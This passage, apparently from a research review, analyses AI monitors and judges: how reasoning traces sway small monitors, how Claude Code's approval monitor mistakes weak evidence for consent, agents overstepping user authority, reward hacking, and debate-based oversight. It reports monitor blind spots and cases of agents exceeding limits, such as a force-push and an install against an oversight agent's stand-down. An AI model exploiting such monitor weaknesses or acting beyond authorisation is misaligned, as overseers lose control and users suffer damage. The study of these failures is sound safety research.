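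The result is less reassuring for errors that the researchers had not planted. On answers that avoided the planted claim, models flagged their own work 4.3 points less often than the other judges did. Selvam and Ghosh attribute this to a mismatch, since the judges were asked to find any error but the labels covered only the planted claim. A human reviewer checked 25 flags on such answers and found that 22 pointed to other real errors. If most of these flags are right, a judge that raises fewer of them on its own answers may be missing real errors. The reviewer found no missed errors in 31 unflagged answers, but a sample that small could easily miss a four-point gap.

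Sharma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PUZZLING-BENCH*, had Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 judge nine models' answers to 255 puzzles. They defined a judge's own-family bonus as the accuracy it gave models from its own family minus the average accuracy the other two judges gave those models. With a clean reference answer for each puzzle, the bonuses were +0.3, −0.1 and +0.2 points. With an earlier set of references, some of which contained only a step in the solution, Opus 4.8's bonus was +1.4 points. Sharma and colleagues conclude that vague references allow family preference and that clean ones remove it.

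Their explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. A bonus of 1.4 points amounts to about 17 verdicts in 1,200. Two of the three judges were Claude models, so any preference they shared would partly cancel out when the researchers compared either Claude judge with the other two judges. GPT-5.6's bonus doesn't have this problem, because both of its comparison judges came from another family. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) also reports no significant family preference among the three families it tests.

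Self-preference does appear in some tasks that call for broader judgments of quality. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every model that judged medical answers ranked its own answer higher than a panel of outside judges did, and revealing each answer's author to the judges made little difference. *CAREBench* (2026) finds that judges were slightly less likely to call a response unacceptable for child safety when it came from a model in their own family, after allowing for each judge's strictness and each model's overall quality. Standards shared by the writer and the judge could explain part of both results. A model that favors medical answers with many warnings will write such answers and also rate them highly when others write them.

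### The part that comes from overseeing

GPT-5 was an overseer in all three of the formats Khullar and colleagues tested. It judged its own patches almost perfectly in a new conversation, so overseeing by itself added almost no error on this task. AUROC fell by 0.07 to 0.10 because GPT-5 reviewed its patches in the same conversation where it wrote them. The oversight role can expose a model to this problem only when a developer asks the agent to check itself without starting a new conversation.

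We don't know whether the bias is specific to giving ratings. A model asked to build on its insecure patch might overlook the flaw just as often, in which case the bias would reflect a general tendency to stand by earlier work. That tendency would have limits, because the models Kim and Khashabi tested often gave up correct answers in conversation when a user argued against them. In Khullar and colleagues' experiments, users only asked for a rating, so the models faced no opposing argument. Adding a user's objection to the patch, in both a new conversation and the original one, would show whether a challenge removes the leniency or makes the model reject good work as well.

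## Monitors that read the watched model's reasoning

Moving an action to a new conversation takes it out of the reviewer's own turns, but the reviewer may still read an argument for it. Many developers show their monitors the reasoning trace that the watched model produced before acting. The trace can reveal a plan that the action alone would hide, but it can also give the monitor reasons to excuse something it would otherwise have flagged. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) showed a monitor the same answers with and without the trace, and counted the cases it excused only when it saw the trace.

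### A model trained against its later instructions

Howe and Carroll used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for some outputs over others, to train Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open model from 2024, in five settings. In one, they rewarded it for complying with harmful requests from HarmBench. The other four used two sets of questions, one offering a choice between a safe option and a risky one, and the other between an immediate reward and a larger delayed one. They trained a separate version of the model to choose each of these four options.

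Howe and Carroll then tested each version under a "constitution", a list of principles requiring the opposite of what training had rewarded. For example, a model that had learned to recommend immediate rewards was now told to favour long-term benefit. Over ten rounds of training, the models broke their constitutions more and more often, while defending their choices as consistent with the principles. Howe and Carroll call this motivated reasoning, meaning reasoning towards a conclusion already favoured. A model can do this without intending to mislead a monitor, and its trace may record the reasoning accurately.

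The monitor was Llama 3 8B Instruct without the extra training. It judged each response twice, once from the constitution and the final answer and once with the trace as well. Howe and Carroll counted the responses that broke the constitution and were caught by the monitor without the trace but passed with it. The count rose over training in all five settings. Each setting had only about 60 test questions and one training run, and the paper plots the counts without listing them, so the evidence is better for the direction of the change than for its size.

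The experiment can't show how often such traces reach monitors in practice. Every reward in training favoured the behaviour that the constitution later forbade, and Howe and Carroll doubt that a leading developer would train a model this way. They leave open whether a small share of bad training data would have a similar effect.

### Why the count could rise

The count includes only responses that broke the constitution, and these became more common as training went on, so it could have risen without the monitor becoming any easier to mislead. Suppose a model breaks its constitution on 10 of 60 questions early in training and on 50 late in training. Suppose also that the monitor catches every violation when it reads only the answer, but misses one in five when it also reads the trace. The count would then rise from 2 to 10, even though the monitor is misled at the same rate. Dividing the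 count by the number of violations caught from the answer alone would remove this effect, but Howe and Carroll report only the count.

There is separate evidence that the traces changed. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a more capable model from Google, rated the reasoning as increasingly motivated over training. In a sample of 50 responses, 46 of its ratings were within one point of an author's on a five-point scale. But the ratings cover all responses, so a growing share of violations would also raise them.

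The monitor's instructions may also explain some of the changed verdicts. The prompt in the appendix tells the monitor not to judge whether the final choice was correct, only whether the model made "a reasonable, good-faith effort" to apply the principles. In one of its worked examples, a response passes because it engaged with the principles, even though it chose the immediate reward under a constitution favouring long-term value. Evidence of effort appears only in the trace, so a monitor that passed a violation after reading the trace may have been following its instructions. Developers who want to know whether an agent broke a rule should put that question in the monitor's prompt.

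### Results with a stronger monitor

When Howe and Carroll used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the monitor instead, the trace misled it in only 0 to 2 of about 60 cases at every stage of training. In one of these cases, the watched model recommended a fine sword now over a legendary one in a year, although its constitution called for lasting value. Gemini accepted the model's defence as a reasonable interpretation.

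Both monitors had the same job, so the job alone doesn't make a model accept the reasoning it reads. The small monitor's weakness probably comes mostly from its limited ability, but the two monitors differed in more than size. Gemini was trained to reason at length before answering. Howe and Carroll had made the watched models from the same Llama model that served as the monitor, so it may have been unusually likely to accept their arguments. Testing a monitor of similar size from another model family would help separate these explanations.

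A test for a role effect would also have to show the small model the same arguments outside an oversight role. The role may even make the model less likely to be swayed, since three larger Llama models in Kim and Khashabi's comparison gave up fewer correct answers as judges than in conversation.

Stronger monitors cost more to run, and a monitor may have to read everything an agent writes, sometimes while the agent waits. According to Howe and Carroll, it is standard practice to use monitors much smaller than the models they watch. Researchers also use small models to save money. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026), for example, used OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to decide from full traces whether a hint had determined an answer. Cost is an issue even for the largest developers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company monitors all of the model's external work involving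 tools, at "significant compute cost".

A developer can save money by having a small monitor refer suspicious cases to a larger one, but if a trace leads the small monitor to pass a violation, the case never reaches the larger one. A cheap monitor can be stronger than Llama 3 8B. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, for example, was the low-cost model of its generation. But it succeeded against the reasoning of an 8-billion-parameter model, and Howe and Carroll warn that judges may find it harder to assess models as capable as themselves.

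### Cases gained by reading the trace

Howe and Carroll counted the cases that the monitor lost by reading the trace. The net effect also depends on the cases it gained, which are violations that it missed from the answer alone but caught with the trace. If *V* is the number of violations, *L* the number lost and *G* the number gained, then

$$\text{detection rate with trace} - \text{detection rate without trace} = \frac{G - L}{V}.$$

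The paper doesn't report *G*, so it doesn't establish that the small monitor did worse overall when it read the traces. It also doesn't report how the traces affected false alarms. A good explanation might have stopped the monitor from flagging responses that did follow the constitution.

Knowing *G* would also show how many of the lost cases came from inconsistency. Suppose a monitor catches 70% of violations both with and without the trace, but its two verdicts on each response are independent. It will catch 0.7 × 0.3 = 21% of violations only without the trace, and another 21% only with it. Out of 50 violations, it loses about 10 and gains about 10, although the trace has no overall effect. A more consistent monitor would change fewer verdicts in either direction, so consistency could explain part of Gemini's advantage.

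Reading the reasoning could also add little in the four settings with two options, because a monitor can recognise a violation from the final answer, which shows whether the model recommended the immediate or the delayed reward. Reading the reasoning should help more when the answer or action doesn't reveal what the model did, as in some reward hacking.

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues monitored an OpenAI reasoning model that cheated on coding tasks. Their monitor caught 95% of two known kinds of cheating when it could read the model's reasoning, but only 60% when it saw the actions alone. Because it missed only 5% of cases with the reasoning, reading it can have made the monitor miss at most 5% that it would otherwise have caught, and must have helped it catch between 35% and 40% that it would otherwise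 have missed. GPT-4o could also monitor effectively despite being weaker than the model it watched, so a monitor can apparently recognize an open admission of cheating without being able to do the watched model's work.

Reading a trace helps a monitor only if the trace contains something useful. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined openly available reasoning models that had followed misleading hints. In 55.4% of the cases where the trace acknowledged the hint's influence, the final answer did not mention it. The answer acknowledged the influence when the trace did not in only 0.5% of cases, and neither acknowledged it in 11.8%. These figures describe what the texts contain, so they limit what a monitor could gain from the trace but don't measure how much a real monitor would notice.

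Traces can leave out important influences even when the model needs to write one to reach its answer. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, compared how often models gave a particular answer with and without a piece of information in the prompt. Let *p* be the rate with the information and *q* the rate without it. If *p* is larger, then at least

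$$\frac{p-q}{p}$$

of the answers given with the information depended on it, provided that adding it did not increase how often the model reached the answer in other ways. For example, if a model makes the correct diagnosis in 50% of attempts when it knows the patient's sex and 40% when it doesn't, at least a fifth of its correct diagnoses depended on knowing the sex.

Bürger and colleagues then looked only at cases in which the model almost never reached the answer without a trace, so the reasoning could not have been a justification for an answer the model had already reached. On a hard medical task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of these correct diagnoses and one clinical detail influenced at least 24%, but the traces almost never acknowledged either influence. A monitor would find little evidence of such influences in these traces, however capable it was.

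Giving a monitor more text can also make it worse. *How does information access affect LLM monitors* reports that monitors with less information often outperformed those that saw all of an agent's reasoning and tool use. In one coding test with GPT-4.1-mini as the monitor, extracting the relevant material before judging it gave a detection rate 16.8 percentage points higher than the next-best method. At least one commercial coding agent withholds all of its own text from its approval monitor.

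### What developers report

In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) call the improvement in detection from reading the trace "uplift". They want developers to test monitors that see only actions, only reasoning, or both, and to publish an overall score along with the improvements and reductions in detection for each kind of threat. They also want one of the tests to include biased reasoning, because it can mislead a monitor even when the watched model isn't trying to. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all publish some comparison of this kind, but their tasks and measures differ too much to compare the companies directly.

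OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra with all three kinds of monitor. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's explanation that its production monitor reads both reasoning and actions, and that the company scores each monitor by recall, the share of misbehaviour it catches. The difference in recall between two monitors gives only the net gain, which could be small even if one monitor catches many cases the other misses, as long as it also misses nearly as many that the other catches. Recall also doesn't count false alarms.

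The gain from reading a model's reasoning can change when a developer replaces the watched model, even if the monitor stays the same. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its reasoning. According to the system card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, monitorability fell at most output lengths even when the monitor could see everything. The gain measured on Sol may therefore be a poor guide to the gain on Astra.

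### Reasoning that is too hard to check

Even a complete and accurate trace is of little use to a monitor that can't tell whether the reasoning is sound. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) therefore distinguish faithfulness from monitorability in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*. A trace is faithful if it reflects the internal computation that produced the answer. A behaviour is monitorable, for a particular kind of monitor, if that monitor detects it in new cases better than a simple baseline does. They argue that evidence for one property doesn't establish the other.

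They tested this with three openly available models that looked for security flaws in code. A jury of GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-4.1 read the code, the model's reasoning trace and final answer, and a reference answer, then classified the analysis as correct, partially correct or incorrect. On 59 analyses by DeepSeek-14B, the smallest of the watched models, the jury matched the human label 42% of the time, below the 53% it would have scored by calling every analysis correct.

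The jury's main weakness was missing faults. Across the three watched models, it caught only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses. All four were among DeepSeek-14B's 16 incorrect analyses, so the jury caught none of the 18 by the two larger models. In one case, DeepSeek-14B claimed that null characters, which mark the end of a piece of text, could make a program write past its allotted memory. All three jurors accepted the claim, which was wrong because the functions that measured and copied the text all stopped at the same null character.

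Some of the misses were only partial, because the jury used the "partially correct" label more than twice as often as the human reviewers did. When Li and colleagues demanded quoted evidence from the code for each condition a flaw requires, the jury went to the other extreme and called almost nothing correct, so it still wasn't a good judge.

The task was difficult for people too, but an independent expert with the same material did much better than the jury. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.56 between the expert and the original human labels. It was about 0.15 between the jury and either the expert or the original labels.

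This is good evidence that a monitor can have all the relevant information and still judge badly, but weaker evidence that the traces were faithful. Li and colleagues suppressed a pattern of activity inside DeepSeek-14B associated with identifying a flaw, which changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases. Suppressing random patterns changed the verdict in 5 to 11 cases. This modest difference suggests that the pattern affects the answer, but the researchers don't treat it as proof that the written reasoning is faithful. The jury also always saw the trace, so the result doesn't show whether reading it helped or hurt.

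A monitor can also succeed without needing the trace. In a second test, Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 whether a false expert endorsement had changed a model's answer to a factual question. GPT-5.4 was right in all 22 cases, but so was a rule based only on the final answer, because every changed answer matched the endorsed option and every unchanged answer was correct.

Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, measured how much monitors rely on the conclusion when they are supposed to check the reasoning. Eight monitors looked for errors in fixed traces, with varying access to a reference answer. Full access raised balanced accuracy from 0.637 to 0.796. This measure averages the share of faulty traces caught and the share of sound traces passed, so guessing would score 0.5. With full access, the monitors caught 30 percentage points more of the traces that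 ended in a wrong answer, but 8 points fewer of those that reached the right answer through a faulty step, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

Yeadon and colleagues then gave seven monitors a false reference answer that contradicted the conclusion of a sound trace. The share of sound traces that the monitors flagged rose by 58 percentage points. In 82.9% of the newly flagged cases, the monitors claimed to find an error in an intermediate step of the reasoning, although those steps were correct.

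## An approval monitor in a commercial coding agent

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, hides the agent's words from its monitor to guard against persuasive reasoning. By default, Claude Code used to ask the user before it ran a command or changed a file. In auto mode, the monitor makes many of those decisions instead. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan by November 2026, so many people now rely on this monitor without having chosen it.

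### Two stages

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor that checks riskier actions, such as terminal commands and web requests. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead without review. The monitor ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at launch.

A quick filter first reads the transcript and gives a one-word verdict, under instructions to block when in doubt. If it allows the action, the action runs without a second review. If it blocks the action, the same model reads the same input again, this time with an instruction to reason carefully before deciding, and can release the action. The design saves money because most actions skip this slower stage.

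When the monitor blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user how to proceed.

Under the monitor's prompt, the user's messages determine what the agent may do. Anything the agent decides on its own is unauthorised until the user approves it, and a question like "can we fix this?" doesn't count as an instruction.

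### What the monitor reads

The monitor receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, which are the commands and requests the agent issues. Claude Code removes the agent's prose and the results of those calls, such as file and web page contents, from the monitor's input.

Anthropic withholds the agent's messages because the agent might talk the monitor into a bad decision, for instance by writing that the user had implicitly approved the action earlier. This worry is realistic, since Howe and Carroll found that a reasoning trace can sway a small monitor. Anthropic also withholds tool results so that the monitor can't read and obey hostile instructions that an outsider may have planted in them.

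Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an outside test of such instructions in which none of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded when Claude models ran without these safeguards, so the monitor had almost nothing to prevent, and the test gives little evidence of its own contribution.

### False alarms and missed faults

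Anthropic tested the monitor on three sets of actions. The first was a sample of real actions from its employees' sessions. The second contained real "overeager" actions, in which the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorised. The third contained synthetic attempts to leak data.

| Test set | Type of error | Filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
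| 52 real overreaching actions | Missed faults | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Missed faults | 1.8% | 5.7% |

These figures imply that the reasoning stage released about 95% of the harmless actions that the filter had stopped but only about 11% of the overreaching ones, so it distinguishes the two well. Even so, the filter had caught about six in ten of the real overreaching actions that the full monitor missed, and the reasoning stage then released them.

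The 17% figure is very uncertain. About nine misses in 52 overreaching actions gives a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The percentages may be averages over several runs, because the filter's 6.6% can't come from single verdicts on 52 actions (three misses would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%). Repeated runs would reduce the noise from the monitor's inconsistent verdicts, but the test would still cover only 52 actions.

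The interval is also valid only if the 52 cases are typical. They came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so they exclude overreach that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used them to tune the filter, so the results are probably somewhat better than they would be on new cases. The interval for the synthetic leaks is much narrower, about 4% to 7%, but it applies only to that kind of attack.

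Most of the monitor's blocks could still be false alarms. If 10 actions in 10,000 overreach, the monitor would block about eight of them, along with about 40 harmless actions. Developers can tolerate this because the agent usually needs only one more attempt after a false alarm.

The monitor did much worse in an outside test. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote requests that deliberately left the target, extent or risk of the action unclear. Across the 160 actions the monitor judged, it missed 70.3% of the overreaching ones and blocked 31.9% of the permitted ones. It therefore blocked overreaching and permitted actions at about the same rate, which is no better than chance on this material. The researchers attribute the gap between their results and Anthropic's to the different workload. The monitor seems very prone to error when consent is ambiguous, so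 its overall error rate depends heavily on how often users give ambiguous instructions.

### Comparing the inputs

Anthropic also varied what the monitor read. Adding the agent's messages and the tool results made it worse at judging overreaching actions. When it saw only the tool calls, it missed the fewest faults but blocked actions that users had clearly asked for. Anthropic gives no figures for these comparisons, and in a set of 52 cases, a few verdicts could change by chance.

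Anthropic suggests that the agent's framing may have influenced the monitor's verdicts and that a shorter transcript may be easier to read, but the comparison can't separate these explanations. It also added the agent's messages and the tool results together, so either could have made the verdicts worse. Giving the monitor the same amount of irrelevant text would show the effect of length, and deleting only the agent's justifications from its messages would show the effect of framing.

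The result for the monitor that sees only tool calls has a simpler explanation. A monitor that can't see the user's messages can't mistake them for consent, so it misses fewer bad actions, but it also can't recognise real consent. This looks more like a change in strictness than in the ability to tell good actions from bad.

Extra context had a different effect on another approver, which ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, mainly making it stricter. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, tested this approver on 102 harmful tasks and 102 matching harmless ones. When it read only the command, 44.1% of the harmful tasks ended in harm, and it raised false alarms on 52.0% of the harmless ones. When it read the full dialogue, harm fell to 17.6% and false alarms rose to 61.8%.

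Wu and colleagues then gave the approver a report of what each command had done in a trial run, inside a sealed environment that could be restored afterwards. When the approver saw only the command and the report, one of the 102 harmful tasks ended in harm, compared with eight when it also read the dialogue. The false alarm rate was at most 1% in both cases. The difference is small and comes from a single set of runs, but it is in the same direction as Anthropic's finding. Conversation may help an approver that has little other evidence and distract one that has direct evidence.

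Anthropic has since given its monitor more information, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command could discard unsaved work. These facts come from checks on the environment, so the monitor doesn't have to rely on the agent's account of them. Anthropic strengthened the monitor mainly by adding context of this kind, and Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested it before and after. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Anthropic reports that the miss rate across all of Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. These attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would be likely to do unprompted, so the 7% can't replace the earlier 17%.

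### Mistaking weak evidence for consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as permitted. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to shared code), and the agent might respond with a force-push, which overwrites the recorded history of the code. The user never mentioned overwriting anything. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier. The monitor accepts apparent approval without checking whether it covers all the damage the action could do. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the prompt, but found no wording that helped more than it hurt. The set of real actions contained only about nine misses, so "most" could mean as few as five.

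The law of agency, which governs people who act for others, has a stricter rule. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) cites the principle that an agent who should notice two conflicting readings of an instruction ordinarily has no authority to act. The paper proposes that an agent may act if, for each assumption behind the action, the agent has seen evidence that settles it, the user has confirmed it, or the agent discloses it while the user can still undo the action.

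Auto mode's monitor can check the user's messages for confirmation, but without tool results it often can't determine what the agent has seen. If the agent tries to cancel a job whose number the user never mentioned, the monitor has no way to check whether the agent looked the number up or invented it. Limiting the monitor's input may therefore make consent harder to judge in some cases, even though adding the missing text made the monitor worse overall.

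### The same mistake in models that act

Models also misjudge consent when they do the work themselves. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, gave Claude Code 76 harmless tasks, each with and without a statement of what the user had consented to. With Sonnet 4.6, the model that the monitor used at launch, the agent overstepped in 3.9% of runs with the statement and 15.8% without it. On a set of 500 tasks, the same model overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code but only 1.1% in OpenHands, an agent framework that more often asks before continuing.

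Agents also seem to give little weight to how much damage an action could do. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, varied the wording of 69 routine software operations. Agents acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would have stayed contained, and in 64.0% when it could have spread to shared or live systems. This resembles the monitor's failure to check whether consent covers an action's full consequences. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) describes a real case in which a user said "continué", meaning roughly "keep talking". The agent replied "with your approval, I will proceed to install" and immediately began installing software, although a separate oversight agent had told it to stand down.

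The difficulty may lie in working out limits that nobody has stated. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran four recent models through 286 tasks in several configurations. The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, and more reasoning made almost no difference (19.3% at low effort, 19.1% at high). To score the runs, the researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5 a written list of the actions each user had not authorised, and its verdicts matched a person's in 97 of 100 cases. This suggests that a capable model can usually recognise a breach once someone has written the limit down. It doesn't show that judging is easier than acting, because the judge was a different model from the agents and read each record after the event.

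The monitor's consent errors therefore probably come, at least in part, from the underlying model. Qu and colleagues used different material than Anthropic did, so their results don't show whether the monitoring role adds to these errors. A direct test would be to give Sonnet 4.6 the same session up to the same force-push, asking it in some runs to rule on the action as a monitor and in others to decide as the agent whether to go ahead.

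The oversight role does affect how often the model faces cases that could mislead it. An overeager agent's actions almost always relate to something the user wanted, so the monitor will usually find some text that resembles permission.

### Users who approve without looking

Without the monitor, permission requests go to the user, who rarely refuses. Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts at launch and 97% in August 2026. Most of these prompts were probably for safe commands, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove carelessness. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, which suggests they look harder at some requests than at others.

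To compare the monitor directly with people, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 cases (13.6%), while the monitor blocked the same commands in 937 (89%). Testers refused only six of the commands that the monitor allowed, so adding their review would have raised the number blocked only to 943. The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the monitor's rate stayed the same.

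This is strong evidence that people overlook obvious danger in a stream of prompts. It is weaker evidence about consent, because the commands were dangerous whatever the user had asked for, and the monitor already detects danger well. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, whereas real users have more to lose and know what they meant by the original request, which the monitor tends to misjudge.

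Evidence from real use also favours the monitor. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in their work or habits.

Fatigue also affects people who review finished code. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) follows 400 repeat reviewers through 11,429 reviews of code written by agents. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they left fewer comments. Their approval of code written by people fell over the same period, so they had not simply become more lenient in general. Prompts can also contain too little information for users to review them properly. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), failures of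 user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't make the command's effects clear.

Users can approve more of an agent's actions without paying less attention. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites data showing that experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. They may have been watching the work as a whole instead of checking each step.

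*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cautions that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver and shouldn't count as evidence that the user wants the same decision next time. The monitor sometimes treats an earlier approval as consent to a similar action. If the user clicked "allow" without reading the prompt, the monitor is relying on a decision the user never really made.

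## Judges hearing one advocate or two

Claude Code keeps the agent's arguments away from its monitor, whereas debate lets the judge hear an argument and adds an opponent to attack it. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for a weak judge to oversee stronger systems. Two models argue for opposite answers and a person or a weaker model picks the winner, in the hope that refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly. In 2024, Khan and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears one advocate for one answer. Debate did better when the debaters could read a passage hidden from the judge. The same year, Kenton and colleagues found much smaller gains when the judge could see all the material. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, suggest that some of the earlier benefit came from debaters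 fetching evidence for the judge, not from the judge checking answers better.

### Adding a critic

Elasky and colleagues tested debate without hidden evidence. A strong model, the proposer, answered 976 programming problems or 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver works out a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one. Hidden tests or the exact target grid determined whether each answer was correct. A weaker model then judged the answer after seeing it alone, with the proposer's defence, or in a debate where a critic also said whether it agreed and argued its case.

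The proposer always defended its own answer. In many earlier experiments, the advocate argued for an assigned answer that was wrong half the time, so a judge who always agreed would score 50%. Here, a judge who always agreed would be right as often as the proposer, which makes consultancy harder to beat.

The table shows missed faults, then false alarms, each as a percentage of all answers. The last column shows the same measure for the critic's own decision to agree or disagree.

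| Proposer and judge | Task | Answer alone | One advocate | Advocate and critic | Critic's own errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 17.0 / 4.7 | 16.0 / 3.5 | 8.7 / 3.4 | 7.2 / 3.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 13.3 / 10.8 | 18.3 / 0.8 | 8.3 / 0.0 | 8.3 / 0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 16.0 / 21.0 | 27.7 / 2.5 | 18.5 / 0.8 | 20.2 / 1.7 |
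| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 13.0 / 3.7 | 13.5 / 4.6 | 13.5 / 3.4 | 17.3 / 3.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 11.3 / 13.8 | 13.3 / 10.3 | 14.9 / 7.5 | 13.0 / 10.7 |

On the puzzles, hearing one advocate made the judges more likely to accept the proposer's answer, whether or not it was right. Claude Opus 4.5 rejected far fewer correct answers after hearing the defence, but accepted many more wrong ones. Its total error still fell, from 37.0% to 30.3%, because the proposer was right more often than not. This rise in agreement hardly appears in two of the three coding pairs, although Elasky and colleagues describe it as a general effect of one-sided argument. The defence moved 57 of Qwen3.5-35B's verdicts from acceptance to rejection and 58 the other way.

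Adding the critic to the single advocate raised macro-F1 by 14.0 points in the first two pairs and 15.7 in the third, but made no measurable difference in the last two. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect answers. If 74% of answers were right, a judge who accepted everything would be 74% accurate but have a macro-F1 of only about 0.42. With a simpler judging prompt, the critic's gain in the first pair was only 7.3 points.

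Missed faults fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points in the three pairs that benefited. These are shares of all answers, so the effect on wrong answers alone is larger. The first proposer was wrong on about 26% of its problems, which means Qwen3.5-35B accepted about 61% of the wrong answers after hearing one advocate and 33% after also hearing the critic. Claude Opus 4.5 missed slightly more faults in debate than when it saw the answer without any argument, but it improved overall because it raised fewer false alarms.

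Adding a second speaker is not enough to improve a judge's verdicts. When two proposers each defended their own answer, macro-F1 rose by 2.1 points in the larger Qwen pair, which could be chance, and fell by 5.6 points in the smaller pair. Long arguments between proposer and critic didn't help either. In 94–99% of cases in the three successful pairs, judges gave the same verdict whether they saw only the critic's opening statement or read the whole debate.

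The results of this kind of experiment depend heavily on the test questions. In earlier work by two of the same researchers, on a popular set of coding tasks, judges seemed to accept 90% of wrong answers with debate and 30% without it. The researchers traced most of the problem to faulty tests and ambiguous instructions, and an automatic review later flagged 57% of the tasks. Some of the "wrong" answers that judges accepted were correct programs that had failed a faulty test.

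### Better critics and judges who check

Elasky and colleagues argue that debate helps when the critic is both better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and faced with a judge who checks its claims instead of just repeating them.

The table supports the first condition. In the three pairs that benefited, the critic made far fewer errors than the judge did with the answer alone (10.7% against 21.7% in the first pair). The gpt-oss critic made more errors than its judge, 20.3% against 16.7%, and the smallest Qwen judge was almost as good as its critic. The critic's advantage over the judge predicted the gain better than either the judge's general ability or how much better the critic was at checking answers than at producing them.

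For the second condition, the researchers had Claude Opus read samples of the verdicts and label whether the judge had done any checking of its own, such as tracing the program or testing the rule on another example. In the successful pairs, judges checked in 78–100% of their correct verdicts, depending on the format. In the other two pairs, adding a critic made the judges check less. The rate fell from 82% with one advocate to 31% in debate for gpt-oss-20B, and from 67% to 53% for Qwen3-4B. When the judges saw only the opening statements, the rates fell from 67% to 16% and from 61% to 25%, respectively. No person verified the labels, so the exact rates are uncertain, but labelling errors would have to differ greatly between formats to produce drops this large.

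In one problem, the proposer's program printed 4 for an input of zero, when the correct output was 1. The critic pointed to that input, but the gpt-oss judge wrote a table of test cases in which the program used a nonexistent special rule for zero and printed 1. The judge accepted the program with 99% confidence. In a successful case, a critic argued that a program accepted impossible inputs, and the Qwen judge found the bug by building a test that neither side had tried.

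These examples make the second condition plausible, but the results don't establish it, because both conditions failed in the same two pairs. Neither of those critics was much better than its judge, so even a judge who checked every claim would have gained little from them. gpt-oss-20B's checking fell by more than half while its missed faults stayed at 13.5%, so its checks can't have been much more useful than the critic's opinion.

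The successful judges did not need to check the critic either. If Qwen3.5-35B had copied the critic's decision every time, it would have erred on 10.7% of answers, slightly less than its 12.1% error rate in debate. Copying was safe because the critic was free to agree and its instructions rewarded it for being right. A critic that had to oppose every answer would be useless to a judge that copied it, so checking should matter most in the kind of debate that Irving and colleagues proposed. Testing this would require pairing a judge that rarely checks with a much better critic.

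Elasky and colleagues call their explanation a hypothesis because it rests on five pairs. The three successful pairs are also the most capable, so the critic's advantage and the judge's checking could both reflect general ability.

### One model as critic and as judge

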